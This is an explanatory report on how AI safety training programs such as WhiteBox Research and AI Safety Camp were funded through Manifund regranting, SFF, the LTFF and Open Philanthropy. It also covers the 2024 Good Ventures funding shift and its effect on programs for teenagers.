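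In 2025 Manifund had raised $2.25 million and announced 10 regrantors, each with at least $100,000 to give. Most of them worked on AI safety at companies or research groups, including Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research. Three more joined later. Up to June 2026 the regrantors made 146 grants totaling $2.0 million. The average grant was about $14,000, well under half the LTFF's usual size. Five recognizable training programs received about $230,000 in total, half of which went to Apart Research, which was then close to running out of money.

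Manifund encouraged regrantors to make grants of $5,000 to $50,000 to new projects that large funders had not noticed, rather than act like a smaller Open Philanthropy. It considered an organization less suitable if it had already raised $1 million. It also advised that Open Philanthropy and SFF, which were slower but had far more money, were better placed to fund an organization's yearly plans. This is a serious limitation for training programs, because a new course fits the scheme well in its first year but by its third cohort mostly needs money to cover the same expenses again.

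### What an early pledge does to other donors

Regrantors publish their reasons for each grant, and Manifund hopes other donors will give more readily after reading them. Its best example is Timaeus, a research group. Manifund thinks favorable comments from two regrantors in 2023 probably helped Timaeus raise more from SFF.

Some regrantors deliberately leave part of a request unfunded. Ryan Kidd, the co-director of MATS, did this with a project to analyze the impact of AI safety organizations, partly to leave room for others and partly because he had a conflict of interest. This is a reasonable way to stretch a small budget if other donors are about to give, but the risk is that they won't. In WhiteBox's case, Araujo explained his reasons at length and named the sum still missing, but attracted almost no further funding.

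His pledge may have helped WhiteBox get its LTFF grant. WhiteBox had planned to apply to the LTFF from the beginning, and by the time the LTFF decided, there was a favorable public review by someone who had interviewed the whole team. But the LTFF might have approved the grant anyway.

A pledge can matter more when it brings a request up to its minimum. In late 2024 Gavin Leech wanted to update a survey of AI safety research and needed at least $8,000. Nanda paid enough to reach that minimum, according to Manifund's *5 homegrown EA projects, seeking small donors*. The other four projects on that list had each raised between $0 and $16,000, well short of their goals. Manifund had picked them because they needed donors, so they had probably done worse than the average request.

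### Speculation grants and matching pledges

SFF can pay quickly in a similar way, through speculation grantors who have budgets to award outside the fund's main rounds. Manifund names these grants as one of the models for its own regranting.

A speculation grant doesn't guarantee a main grant. AI Safety Camp received $30,000 from speculation grantors in the year before its early 2025 appeal, but nothing from the main round. According to organizer Remmelt Ellen's *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, the feedback was that one person strongly believed in the project, but SFF had about 100 projects to consider and money had become tighter. A program in that position has a few months of pay but still needs to raise most of its budget.

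SFF's matching pledges depend on other donors, as Open Philanthropy's match for the LTFF did, so organizers still have to run a fundraising campaign. The speculation grant is much more useful for a program that must pay a venue deposit next week.

### A round that rewarded many small gifts

In August 2024, to give ordinary participants more influence, Manifund's *Announcing the $200k EA Community Choice* offered people in effective altruism $100 each to give to community projects, plus up to seven $100 bonuses for things such as organizing a local group or working full-time at a related organization. An anonymous donor supplied $100,000 for these gifts and another $100,000 to match them. Training programs were eligible, and Manifund's follow-up page, *EA Community Choice*, lists AI Safety Camp and Apart's hackathons as examples of projects Manifund would like to fund.

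The match followed a formula called quadratic funding. For each project, Manifund takes the square root of every donor's gift, adds up the roots and squares the sum. It then divides the matching pool in proportion to the results. Suppose two programs each raise $400 and share a pool of $1,000:

| | Gifts | Sum of square roots | Squared | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | One of $400 | 20 | 400 | $200 |
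| Program B | Four of $100 | 40 | 1,600 | $800 |

Program B gets four times as much because it has four supporters. Even a tiny gift from a new donor raises a program's match. If a second person gave Program A $10, its squared sum would rise to about 536 and its match to about $251, so the $10 would bring in another $51, taken from Program B's match. Some donors used small gifts as votes. Nanda, for example, gave MATS a token sum because he thought MATS needed too much money for the round to be a good source.

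Donors can exploit the same formula by splitting a donation across several accounts. If Program A's one donor gave $100 from each of four accounts, the two programs would tie and get $500 each. The results also depended on who claimed money in time. In *Evaluations from Manifund's EA Community Choice initiative*, a participant describes sharing decisions about $600 with a partner because the money had run out before the partner could claim any.

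Several readers of the announcement argued about the anonymous donor. One community organizer thought groups should have learned from FTX to check where their money came from, and did not want to rely on Manifund to do it. Others thought that few groups would investigate a gift of $5,000 or $10,000. One of them advised groups not to count on the money until it reached the bank.

### What the programs raised

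WhiteBox Research asked for funding again in the summer of 2024, seeking $136,240 for a second cohort, or at least $86,400. It now had much more to show. Four of its trainees had come third in an AI security hackathon, and survey respondents rated their likelihood of recommending the training at 9.5 out of 10 on average. WhiteBox raised $2,005, about 2% of its minimum, in 14 payments, the largest of which was $575. Some of the money probably came from the Community Choice round, which was running at about the same time.

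In September the LTFF rescued the plan again by approving $93,200, enough for the cheaper version, and the second cohort went ahead. Over the two years, Manifund supplied about 9% of the money WhiteBox received from Manifund and the LTFF combined. Meta Charity Funders had rejected WhiteBox, and no donors had shown interest through the Nonlinear Network, where applicants show their proposals to many donors at once.

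Other programs did better when they found a willing regrantor:

| Program | Date of main gift | Raised on Manifund | Largest known gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhiteBox, first cohort | 2023 | $12,420 | $12,000, Renan Araujo |
| WhiteBox, second cohort | 2024 | $2,005 | $575 |
| Asterisk AI Blogging Fellowship | June 2025 | $70,000 | $60,000, Neel Nanda |
| Groundless Alignment Residency | October 2025 | at least $15,000 | $15,000, Richard Ngo |
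| PIBBSS | December 2025 | about $51,000 | $25,000, Gavin Leech |

The Asterisk fellowship, which helps people start writing about advanced AI, got all its money from two regrantors. Nanda gave $60,000 and Austin Chen, who runs Manifund, gave $10,000. PIBBSS was already an established fellowship with a six-figure LTFF grant, so its Manifund money was a supplement. Longterm Wiki's *PIBBSS* gives its Manifund total as about $51,000. If that includes Leech's gift, he supplied roughly half.

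AI Safety Tokyo, a local group, used another Manifund scheme, in which investors buy a share of a project and get paid if it later wins a prize. Projects that the blog Astral Codex Ten did not fund directly in its 2024 grant round could look for investors on Manifund. The prediction market *Which ACX Grants 2024 impact certs will meet their minimum funding* records that the Tokyo group reached its minimum. Manifund reports that 12 projects reached their minimums, raising about $50,000 in total, or an average of a little over $4,000 each. Manifund had trouble finding investors and became less enthusiastic about the scheme.

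Small donors account for very little of this money. In 2023, the site received 150 public requests, and about 40 people with no connection to Manifund gave $95,000, less than 5% of the $2.0 million in grants that year. Even MATS, a well-known program, got $150,000 of the roughly $190,000 it raised there in 2023 from one regrantor. A program seeking money there therefore depended mostly on one of a dozen or so people liking its request, and those people generally preferred projects they had found themselves.

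### Was it worth the organizers' time?

The best argument for Manifund is speed. By 2025 it could get money into a bank account less than a week after a regrantor recommended a grant, while a large funder might take months to answer. Chen had been an applicant himself, and in Manifund's *Find funding fast* he stresses how much an early "yes" can matter. With a small grant, a founder can book a room or turn down another job.

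Araujo's early grant doesn't seem to have let WhiteBox's founders start paid work any sooner. WhiteBox had the money by about September 2023 but used it for salaries only from around December 1, after the LTFF had approved the larger sum. The grant may have kept the founders interested while they waited.

A clearer benefit of openness was specific feedback. Yadav criticized WhiteBox's mentoring plan publicly, and WhiteBox later recruited three outside researchers as mentors. Most funders would have handled the same doubts in private, perhaps with a short rejection that didn't explain them. A public request can also reach donors who give elsewhere. Kidd told Manifund that someone had contacted him about funding MATS after seeing its page.

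Preparing a good request takes a lot of work, though. For its second appeal, which raised $2,005, WhiteBox wrote two budgets and a list of ways the program might fail, and its three staff members combined their forecasts for six goals. It then had to answer comments and file a final report. The team may have been able to reuse the material for the LTFF, but a program with two or three part-time organizers cannot do this much work often. Manifund's workload was also heavy, because the equivalent of one and a half full-time staff had to screen every proposal.

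Manifund made programs only partly independent of large funders. A regrantor could back a project that Open Philanthropy had missed or did not want to support, without anyone else's approval. But most of the 2023 money came from one anonymous donor, and SFF funded most of the smaller budgets, including, in all likelihood, Araujo's. WhiteBox still needed LTFF money to run either cohort.

Donors also considered whether others were giving. Chen gave $1,000 to AI Safety Camp's 2025 request and said he was relying mostly on what he had read online and was confused about why others were not more eager to give. Another donor wondered the same thing and offered $500 on the condition that others gave about 30 times as much. If many donors reason like this, a slow start can discourage giving even when nobody has found anything wrong with the program.

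Professional donors also worry that a project may be asking for money in public because better-informed funders have already rejected it. Nanda raised this concern when he funded the Asterisk fellowship, but he was willing to fund it because he thought it had "fallen through the cracks of the existing funding ecosystem". Organizers can help by listing who has turned them down and why, as WhiteBox partly did, but such a list may also put off donors who have no time to look into the reasons.

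Manifund has continued to expand regranting. Its *Regranting in 2026* asks for at least $2 million for another year and ideally $5 million, which would fund budgets of $200,000 each for 15 experienced regrantors and $50,000 each for 20 others. It argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional's last $100,000, because many people know of a few projects that nobody else has seen. It also invites employees of AI companies to contribute part of their own regranting budgets. More regrantors would give training programs more chances of a first grant, but programs that survive their first year would still need a funder for the next cohort.

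## How did AI Safety Camp keep running after its grants stopped?

AI Safety Camp had to raise money separately for every edition after 2022. By the end of 2023, it had run eight editions, with 74 teams and 251 participants, but had no money for salaries. It survived because its two remaining organizers worked without pay, former participants and other private donors funded a low-budget next edition, and SFF gave it a main grant again in 2025. In the meantime, most participants lost their stipends and the organizers had less time to check and support projects.

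The camp is a part-time online program that lasts about three months. A project lead with some research experience proposes a project, the organizers help turn it into a plan, and the lead picks a team from the applicants, according to the organizers' *Invitation to lead a project at AI Safety Camp*. Team members work about ten hours a week, according to Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's *AI Safety Camp 11 (Virtual Edition 2026)*, so they can keep a job or continue a degree.

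Linda Linsefors started the first camp in 2018, with Remmelt Ellen as co-founder. They later divided the projects between them. Ellen, who believes that nobody can make artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe, took those meant to stop or slow AI development, and Linsefors took the rest. Because project leads bring their own projects, the camp doesn't have to compete for well-known researchers as mentors. This approach lets the camp grow cheaply, but it has also drawn much of the criticism the camp has received.

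### The unpaid 9th edition

The FTX Future Fund gave the camp $290,000 in 2022, partly for its directors' salaries. After FTX went bankrupt, the organizers set aside $255,000 in case the FTX estate demanded it back. Ellen says they asked Open Philanthropy in early 2023 to replace their FTX money, and that it declined.

In June 2023 the organizers froze a year of salary for three staff. Their appeal on Manifund lists this separately from the $255,000, but it is probably the same money, since three people at the camp's rate of $7,000 a month cost $252,000 a year. The operations coordinator had to leave, and Linsefors and Ellen decided to run one more edition as volunteers. The camp still had $99,000 from SFF but could spend it only on stipends, so participants in the 9th edition, in early 2024, could get a small payment even though the organizers were unpaid.

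The edition was still large. The organizers counted 130 participants on 26 projects, about four times as many people as in the 4th edition. Another count gives 159, almost certainly because it includes project leads. The camp's later assessors use 130 for participants other than leads, and the camp had opened applications for 29 projects, so one lead for each would make exactly 159. Not all of those projects went ahead, but 26 projects could also have had 29 leads if a few had more than one.

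The organizers ran the edition unpaid and wrote that, as volunteers, they spent less time than they wanted questioning project leads about their plans. They rejected a third of the proposals for stopping or slowing AI and a fifth of the rest.

### A last appeal that worked

Late in 2023, Ellen and Linsefors asked for money for a 10th edition and published two sample budgets. The cheap $58,000 budget would pay two organizers for four months and give participants no stipends. They would help projects start but have no time to support them continuously or improve the program. The normal $313,000 budget would pay three organizers for six months and give stipends to about 165 people, at $1,500 for each lead and $1,000 for each team member.

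In January 2024 the organizers warned that the current camp might be the last. They had no savings left to run another edition unpaid, and if they took other jobs, somebody would have to rebuild the program from scratch. Lucius Bushnaq, a former participant then working at Apollo Research, had given €5,000. Five other donors had offered $7,000 on Manifund, but would get it back unless offers reached $28,000, enough to pay two people for two months at the camp's rate. With that money, the organizers thought they might get the projects started over two and a half months and then leave the teams to manage alone.

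One reader asked why former participants didn't cover the shortfall, since they could best judge the camp. Linsefors answered that she and Ellen had asked them and received some donations. Alumni donations are a reasonable test of whether participants valued the program, but I wouldn't expect them to pay for a program like this, because many alumni are students or have just started their careers.

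Manifund's staff extended the deadline by two weeks at the organizers' request, and the appeal raised $65,500. The camp also got $7,500 from other private donors and the $30,000 from SFF's speculation grantors. The total of $103,000 was well above the cheap budget and about a third of the normal one.

In mid-2024, Ellen announced on Manifund that the camp had found enough money to cover back pay and salaries for the 10th edition, along with a trial organizer to help assess proposals. He did not name the source, and it isn't clear what happened to the frozen $255,000. By the next appeal, the organizers were counting on only about $21,000 left over from earlier camps.

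AI Safety Camp's 10th edition, in early 2025, had 32 projects and attracted 405 applications, 65% more than the year before. Only team members living in low-income countries got stipends. The organizers estimated that stipends for the others who wanted them would have cost up to $78,000, enough for roughly 70 people at $1,000 each plus a 9% fee.

### What $15,000 or $300,000 would buy

For the 11th edition, the organizers told donors on Manifund what they could do at each level of funding:

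| Raised | What it would pay for | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | $18,000 each for two organizers, with no full program | 10 |
| $40,000 | $30,500 each for two organizers | 25 |
| $70,000 | A third organizer as well | 35 |
| $300,000 | Stipends for more than 150 people as well | 40 |

(The salaries in the first two rows include the $21,000 left over from earlier camps.)

The lowest funding level was mainly meant to keep the organizers from taking other jobs in 2025, so that they could run full editions again when funders had more money. The largest increase, from $70,000 to $300,000, would add only five projects. Stipends made up about three-quarters of the full request, and when a reader suggested that they brought less than a fifth of the benefit, Linsefors more or less agreed. She thought stipends for people in low-income countries were probably worth the cost, but that funding future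 camps should come before stipends for everyone else. So the organizers cut stipends first partly because they thought participants could most easily do without them. Some participants still lost something valuable. Chris Leong, who had led a project, said that a stipend had let him worry less about money and concentrate on the work.

By January 21, 2025, donors had offered about $6,000, and the appeal would fail unless it reached $15,000 by February 1. Ellen said that donations were arriving faster than at the same point a year earlier. The final total is uncertain, but the 11th edition ran from January to April 2026 with 27 projects, five fewer than the year before and close to what the organizers had promised for $40,000.

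Linsefors had stepped back by then. Austin Chen wondered whether organizers were leaving because the camp lacked money, while donors held back because it lacked organizers. Linsefors said she was mainly tired of organizing, as she usually is after running the same event a few times, and that nothing was wrong with the camp. Robert Kralisch, an independent researcher once funded by LTFF, took charge of the technical projects.

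### SFF's return, and Mowshowitz's recommendation

In its appeals, the camp emphasizes a recommendation from Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI blog. In late 2024 he wrote that the camp was by all accounts "the gold standard for this type of thing", and that if he were going to back a program for bringing in new talent, he would start there.

Mowshowitz (2024), in *The Big Nonprofits Post*, explains that he gave talent development low priority that year because he saw so much good direct work to fund and expected other people to pay for training. He therefore put the camp at the top of a category that he mostly wasn't funding. He was also a "recommender" (evaluator) in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round, according to the fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). The camp got no main grant in that round, but the fund recommended $319,000 for two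 projects that had started at the camp.

Mowshowitz also warns donors against considering only the effect of their next dollar, because that punishes organizations that can operate on little money. The warning fits the camp, whose organizers had already run an edition without pay. A donor could reasonably guess that they would find a way to run another, and so donate to someone else.

In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended a main grant of $200,000 to the camp (*SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025), but only $90,000 came without conditions. The other $110,000 was a matching pledge that would pay a dollar for each dollar the camp raised elsewhere by March 31, 2026.

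The whole recommendation came from the three evaluators in the Freedom Track. The six in the Main Track and the three in the Fairness Track recommended nothing for the camp. SFF also calculates what an evaluator with everyone's average views would give, and that figure was zero too. Since evaluators rate the value of each additional dollar, some may have thought the camp worth funding but not beyond $200,000. Still, the result suggests that most were not keen. SFF's process favors projects that at least one evaluator is excited about, which helped the camp.

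Mowshowitz and Nell Watson were both evaluators in the Freedom Track. Watson had run projects at the camp over several editions and praised it on its Manifund page. The third evaluator is anonymous, and SFF doesn't publish how much each of them recommended. Watson and Mowshowitz had also been in that track in 2024, when the camp got no main grant, so a change of evaluators probably doesn't explain why the camp did better in 2025. More money might explain it, since the Freedom Track's recommendations came to about $14 million in 2025, when SFF had expected between $2 million and $4 million. Accepting part of the grant as matching may also have helped, because SFF's algorithm gave a higher rating to applicants who did.

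To claim the match, the camp asked the public for donations again. In *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*, Ellen set a minimum of $20,000 and a goal of $90,000. The first $126,000 would cover the 12th edition's basic costs, including up to $1,000 per project for tools and computing. Anything beyond that, up to $180,000, would let the organizers plan further ahead and look for another colleague. In late January 2026 nobody had yet offered anything through the site, although the camp had already claimed $20,000 of the match from other gifts. It later reported that only $50,000 of the match remained, so outside donors had given about $60,000 in qualifying gifts by then.

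The Survival and Flourishing Fund was more generous in its 2026 round. It lists $255,000 for the camp: $90,000 from Jaan Tallinn, another $28,000 from him as matching, and $137,000 from Dustin Moskovitz. Even without the match, this is more than the organizers had said they needed for the 12th edition and some reserves. More than half of the total came from Moskovitz, although Open Philanthropy, which advises his foundation, had turned the camp down three years earlier. If the camp keeps to its usual calendar, the 12th edition will start in January 2027.

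### Why did funders decline?

In their first appeal, the organizers said they had contributed to the shortage by spending little time meeting funders or explaining their views. They also said that one evaluator had handled their applications to both SFF and the LTFF. This meant that one person's opinion could cut off two of the camp's main sources of money. The evaluator was too busy to look closely, but guessed that he was not very interested in most of the projects, or in the ones about stopping AI.

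That evaluator was presumably Oliver Habryka, who later described his assessment for the LTFF. He had no complaint about the LTFF's grants to the early camps. But the camp had come to depend more on its project leads, so he judged it mainly by them and their plans, and found both much weaker than before 2022. He considered funding only the teams he liked, but decided there were too few and recommended against a grant. He recalled assessing the 2023 edition. If so, the organizers' unpaid work on the next edition can't have caused the weakness he saw, though that work probably made the weakness harder to fix.

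Linsefors replied that this was one person's opinion, and that people in AI safety are often unexcited by most of what others in the field are doing. The camp accepts every project that meets a minimum standard. The lead must have a theory of how the work could reduce risk, and the organizers are strictest about possible harm. Because the projects are so varied, she would expect any evaluator to dislike most of them, but different evaluators to like different ones. She noted that Habryka had stopped recommending grants around the time money became scarce throughout the field.

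I think this answers the charge that the camp lacked judgment better than Habryka's actual reason, because he was comparing the camp with its own earlier editions, which had also been varied. But evaluators who mostly judge the projects will undervalue the camp if it mainly produces trained people.

Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, raised several other doubts when the organizers warned that the camp might end. He saw a more than 30% chance that funders had a good reason for refusing, and asked whether anyone had written the case against the camp. He thought the camp was probably no longer attracting the best people because MATS had become more prestigious. Nearly all the papers the camp listed dated from 2021 or earlier. Of the two later ones, one was in a journal he considered second-tier and the other in a conference workshop. He also worried about Ellen's judgment, because Ellen kept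 sharing a collaborator's writings on the limits of controlling AI, which Kwa and some other researchers considered crankery. Some of the camp's projects were about the same ideas.

We can't conclude much from the camp's papers. Bushnaq pointed out that the camp had listed only eight since 2018, so two in the latest two years was hardly a collapse. With numbers this small, one good project could reverse the trend. Papers per participant probably fell, but Linsefors said the camp had never aimed mainly at publishing. Its value came from people learning to do research, and the list didn't include what they published afterwards.

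Ellen accepted that he had shared some of the writings before they were clear enough to persuade anyone, and that this had caused friction. He defended the arguments and pointed out that SFF had funded the collaborator's work. Bushnaq had seen Ellen post similar material during the edition Bushnaq took part in, and still thought the program was excellent. The dispute affects the minority of projects that Ellen supervised. The 2024 and 2025 editions each had about five projects on stopping or pausing AI, and about five times as many on other subjects.

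A former participant from 2021 worried more about possible harm than wasted effort. Three of the four stop-AI projects in the 9th edition involved communication or politics, and the former participant feared that inexperienced people could do this badly and make the whole field look careless. Ellen answered that each project had a narrow scope. One, for example, would only assess possible messages to the US Congress, not run a campaign, and he had hesitated over it until its lead found team members with experience in policy communication. The former participant still thought the camp was probably good overall. Chen objected to the stop-AI projects because he disliked the polarization they could cause and thought that reaching AGI sooner might even be good.

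Ellen also thought Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field, had refused because the camp fit none of its programs, which supported individuals, university courses and schemes that select highly talented young people. He had heard that another organization had to choose research subjects that Open Philanthropy's staff liked, and neither he nor Linsefors was willing to do that. He had also publicly criticized Open Philanthropy for supporting companies that build AGI, and admitted that this can't have helped.

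### Who the camp is for

Supporters say that comparing the camp with MATS misses the camp's purpose. MATS gives a few carefully chosen people extensive help from established researchers, while the camp gives a little help to many people, including some whom MATS would reject and some who can't leave a job to attend MATS. Linsefors argued that only someone who believed in perfect selection could think MATS was enough, and added that some people attend the camp and later get into MATS.

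Tristan Williams, who led a project in the camp's 9th edition, thought he lacked the experience to lead one at SPAR, another part-time research program. The camp judged him mainly on his idea, and two of his team members then moved toward AI safety work. Marcel Mir joined just after finishing a law degree, helped design a way to meet a transparency rule in the EU's AI Act, and was about to start a job in Brussels at the Center for Democracy and Technology. These accounts come from a fundraising page, where satisfied people are much more likely to comment. Linsefors knew of one participant who regretted joining because they could have learned more elsewhere.

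Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who took part in the camp in 2021–22, thought MATS had more impact but cost about 50 times as much. Linsefors took him to mean the cost per participant. She put the camp's cost at $600 to $3,000 a person and guessed that MATS spent around $50,000, which would make the ratio between about 17 and 83. Hobbhahn thought the camp worked best for people who wanted to find out whether they suited the field.

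The organizers also cite the $1.4 million that camp projects had gone on to raise by early 2025. This is decent evidence that other funders liked some of the results, but about 65% of the money went to two recipients. AI Standards Lab, which came out of a project on policy for high-risk AI, raised about $594,000, and the project Ellen leads on the limits of controlling AGI raised another $305,000.

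Some supporters wanted the camp to be more selective as well. Leong, who valued his time there, thought newcomers would learn more if the organizers required every project to have a strong case for its impact. Linsefors said they already required this. For the 12th edition, the organizers promised to check research assumptions more rigorously when people apply, which partly addresses the critics' concerns.

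### The Arb Research assessment

Before the January 2024 warning, the organizers had commissioned Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, a study of how many people became AI safety researchers because of the camp. Sam Holton, who had no connection with the camp, led the investigation. But Holton and Yagudin (2024) disclose that both of Arb's directors are camp alumni with friends in the community, and that they invited the organizers, among others, to comment before publication. One director, Gavin Leech, appears in the report as an example of a typical researcher the camp had produced.

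Arb surveyed participants from every edition and got 24 answers, about 10% of the total. Four people said the camp was pivotal to their starting research on AI safety, and another eight said it nudged them in a direction they were already taking. Since people with strong feelings are more likely to answer, Arb also looked up 101 participants from the 4th, 5th and 6th editions. Of these, 21 first published on AI or AI safety after the camp, not counting their camp project or anything that followed from it. After excluding those with earlier research experience in AI or related fields, Arb found eight people, or 7.9% of the 101, who plausibly changed direction after the camp.

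From this Holton estimated, with 70% confidence, that between 5% and 10% of participants become AI safety researchers who would not otherwise have done so. The organizers were proposing to spend $60,000 to $300,000 a year on roughly 100 participants, so each new researcher could cost anywhere from $6,000 to $60,000. The report's main figure is narrower, $12,000 to $30,000, because it pairs the small budget with the 5% rate and the large budget with the 10% rate. That pairing makes sense if a larger budget raises the share of participants who become researchers, but Arb had no evidence on whether it does.

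The estimate is imprecise, since eight successes among 101 people would be consistent with a true rate of about 4% to 15% if those people were a random sample. A larger problem is that people who apply to a safety camp are already interested in safety and might have entered the field anyway. Arb had no comparison group, such as applicants who narrowly missed a place, so it had to judge case by case who would have done so. If none of the people who ignored the survey changed direction because of the camp, the rate falls to 1.6%, though Arb reasonably considers this too pessimistic.

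The study can't settle the dispute with Habryka and Kwa because it tracked the wrong years. Both mainly doubted the later editions, and the 6th took place in spring 2022. Arb had a good reason to choose older editions, since participants needed time to publish, but it then applied their results to a camp with a different format and many more people. Arb also didn't try to judge the quality of anyone's research. Kwa objected to this in particular, because he thought a few researchers produce most of the value and the number of new researchers is therefore a poor measure of it.

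Arb shows fairly well that the camp was cheap enough to be worth funding even at a modest success rate. Arb's main cost figure is well below $53,000, the average cost of a year of LTFF support for someone learning to do safety research, although people often get such support at a later stage. Holton had expected to find almost nobody who owed their career to the camp, but found several clear cases.

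Arb notes that producing more researchers won't advance the field if it is short of money rather than people. The LTFF was already putting stronger applicants on hold in 2023, so a newcomer from the camp would have joined a long queue. By early 2025 the camp's organizers were telling donors that the field mainly lacked money for salaries and people who could manage organizations. They asked for support partly so that the camp would still be available when there were more jobs for its graduates.

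## What did Good Ventures stop funding in 2024, and did that reach training programs?

In June 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes" and, by default, take on no new causes in the near term. The change directly affected only a few training programs. At least two, both for teenagers, got their final grants from Open Philanthropy within the next year, and both were still running in 2026. The change may also have affected others indirectly, since groups that lost Good Ventures' support had to ask other donors for money. That could be one reason AI Safety Camp heard that money at SFF had become tighter.

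The sub-causes made up less than 5% of Good Ventures' yearly grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. Good Ventures was not closing any program entirely, and it generally planned to keep increasing its grants in existing areas through Open Philanthropy. It had already told the affected grantees, and it apologized to them. It took responsibility for the decision, which it said Open Philanthropy's staff had not made.

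Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, passed on the news the same month in *An update from Good Ventures* (Berger, 2024). He added that his staff would now need a stronger case for any grant that could take up much of Good Ventures' "bandwidth", meaning its leaders' time and attention. This could affect unusual projects in any field, not just the sub-causes that Good Ventures was leaving.

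### The unpublished list

Neither organization published a list of the sub-causes. Moskovitz answered many comments under Berger's post but said he was giving few details because each one gave people something more to attack. He has since deleted his account, so the forum shows his comments as anonymous. Most of what is known therefore comes from grantees.

Berger gave one example, research on digital minds, which asks whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore this as a new area, so Good Ventures was refusing an expansion rather than ending a program. A few months later, grantees described what had happened to them in the forum thread *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* Rethink Priorities, a research organization, wrote that Good Ventures had stopped funding work on farmed invertebrates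 and wild animals. The Shrimp Welfare Project and a foundation for insect research also reported losses.

In AI safety, the best-known loss was at Lightcone Infrastructure, which Oliver Habryka runs. It maintains the LessWrong forum and Lighthaven, an event venue in Berkeley. In *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us about the effective altruism community's ecosystem and funding*, Pollock quotes a fundraising appeal in which Lightcone told donors that Good Ventures would no longer accept recommendations to fund it. Lightcone said the same applied to projects that did almost any "rationality community building", even as a small part of their work. The rationality community is a loose network of people, many of them on LessWrong, who try to reason better and often worry about AI. Consistent with Lightcone's account, Moskovitz wrote that he no longer wanted to be responsible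 for that community, even if funding it seemed to do more good than harm.

| Area | Evidence that Good Ventures would not fund it | Position in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital minds | Berger confirmed it | Open to funding it |
| Farmed invertebrates and wild animals | Several grantees reported it | Not mentioned |
| Rationality community building | Lightcone reported it, and Moskovitz's comments agree | Not mentioned |
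| Some right-of-center AI policy advocacy | Open Philanthropy's staff confirmed it in late 2024 | Open to more of it, case by case |
| Macrostrategy (research on humanity's long-term prospects) | Inferred from the 2025 update | Open to more of it, case by case |
| Community-building with minors | The head of one program reported such a policy at Open Philanthropy, but did not say it was part of the June decision | Not mentioned |
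| Gene editing | One forum user listed it | Not mentioned |

The last column comes from Open Philanthropy's update of October 1, 2025. Open Philanthropy did not expect the changes to make a huge difference in practice, because by then it was working more with other donors. The update did not cover rationality or work with minors, two of the areas that matter most to training programs.

### Moskovitz's reasons

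Good Ventures officially said that it had expanded too fast and had not planned properly for how much of its leaders' time and energy each new cause or sub-cause took. It wanted to focus on fewer strategies that its leaders believed in more strongly, and accepted that this very likely meant giving up some valuable opportunities.

In the comments, Moskovitz wrote that the cuts were in areas where he had little conviction and the work could cause him a lot of pain. Insect welfare, for example, cost little, but he had thought about it for a long time without being persuaded and preferred to leave it to someone who felt strongly about it. He had accepted other stressful work, such as his national political giving, because he believed in it.

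Moskovitz also felt responsible for what grantees did later. Many people in San Francisco resented him for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney he had not voted for. His only connection to Boudin was a 2019 grant, for unrelated work, to a group that later backed Boudin. For the same reason, Moskovitz doubted that he could avoid blame by giving a lump sum to an independent grantmaker. He did not apply this argument to training programs, but a funder who thinks this way might well hesitate to support them, since nobody can vouch for what their graduates will do.

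Moskovitz had a more specific objection to the rationality community, whose members try to judge an idea separately from the other opinions of the person who holds it. He thought this made room for people with extreme views, and he didn't want to learn later that he had paid to give a platform to someone he loathed. He had first tried to remove only the troublesome grants, but found that his impressions when he approved a grant didn't predict the outcome well enough. He didn't fully trust Open Philanthropy's judgment either. He therefore excluded broad categories of grants, knowing that this would rule out some good work.

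Habryka answered that a movement trying to understand AI risk can't rule out conclusions in advance just because they sound strange or could embarrass a donor. He thought this openness had attracted other large donors, including Jaan Tallinn, whose money SFF distributes. Moskovitz found it hard to believe that Tallinn's interest depended on anything Open Philanthropy had funded, and thought a different approach might have attracted more donors. Neither had much evidence for what would have happened otherwise.

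### Programs for teenagers

The Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC) is a free camp for talented high school students. It teaches subjects such as estimation and causal reasoning, and now includes some AI safety. In August 2022, Open Philanthropy gave $700,000 over two years for the camp, according to Longterm Wiki's *Center for Applied Rationality*. The next grant, in August 2024, was for $180,000, and Open Philanthropy's *SPARC* calls it an "exit grant".

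SPARC found other money, and by 2026 it had $120,000 from "quant sponsors", presumably quantitative trading firms, according to Manifund's *Supplementing Summer Program for Applied Rationality and Cognition 2026 SPARC*. That covered at least four-fifths of the camp's yearly cost of $100,000 to $150,000. The organizers sought donations on Manifund mainly to support students' own projects and avoid depending entirely on those sponsors. Open Philanthropy described SPARC as a two-week program in 2024. By 2026 it lasted about ten days, but there is no sign that the organizers shortened it to save money.

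Non-Trivial, which the FTX Future Fund had also supported, runs an online fellowship that helps teenagers start research on major world problems. Fellows get $2,000 scholarships, and more than 25,000 people applied in the first year of fellowships, according to EA Forum's *Non-Trivial*. In April 2025 Non-Trivial received an exit grant too, worth $916,374 over two years, or about $458,000 a year, according to Good Ventures' *Non-Trivial*. Its previous grant, which Good Ventures dates to October 2023, was $1,264,691. If that grant was meant to last the 18 months until the exit grant, Non-Trivial's yearly support from Open Philanthropy fell by a little under half.

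Neither exit grant came with a public reason. SPARC could have lost its funding because it taught rationality or because its students were in high school, and the second explanation fits both programs better. In the forum thread on lost funding, the head of Leaf, another program for teenagers, wrote that Open Philanthropy had adopted a policy against community-building grants focused on high school students or minors. Leaf was short of money partly for that reason and had not found a replacement funder.

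Open Philanthropy continued to fund training for older students. In November 2024, it supported research fellowships for undergraduates and graduate students (Good Ventures' *Pivotal Research*) and student workshops on AI safety and biosecurity (Open Philanthropy's *Global Challenges Project*). It is unclear whether the policy on minors was part of the June decision. Good Ventures said in June that it had already notified the affected grantees, but Non-Trivial's exit grant came ten months later, which could mean a long transition or a separate decision. It is also unclear what happened to a third recipient, FABRIC. Open Philanthropy's *FABRIC* lists $500,000 over two years for its free rationality camps for young people.

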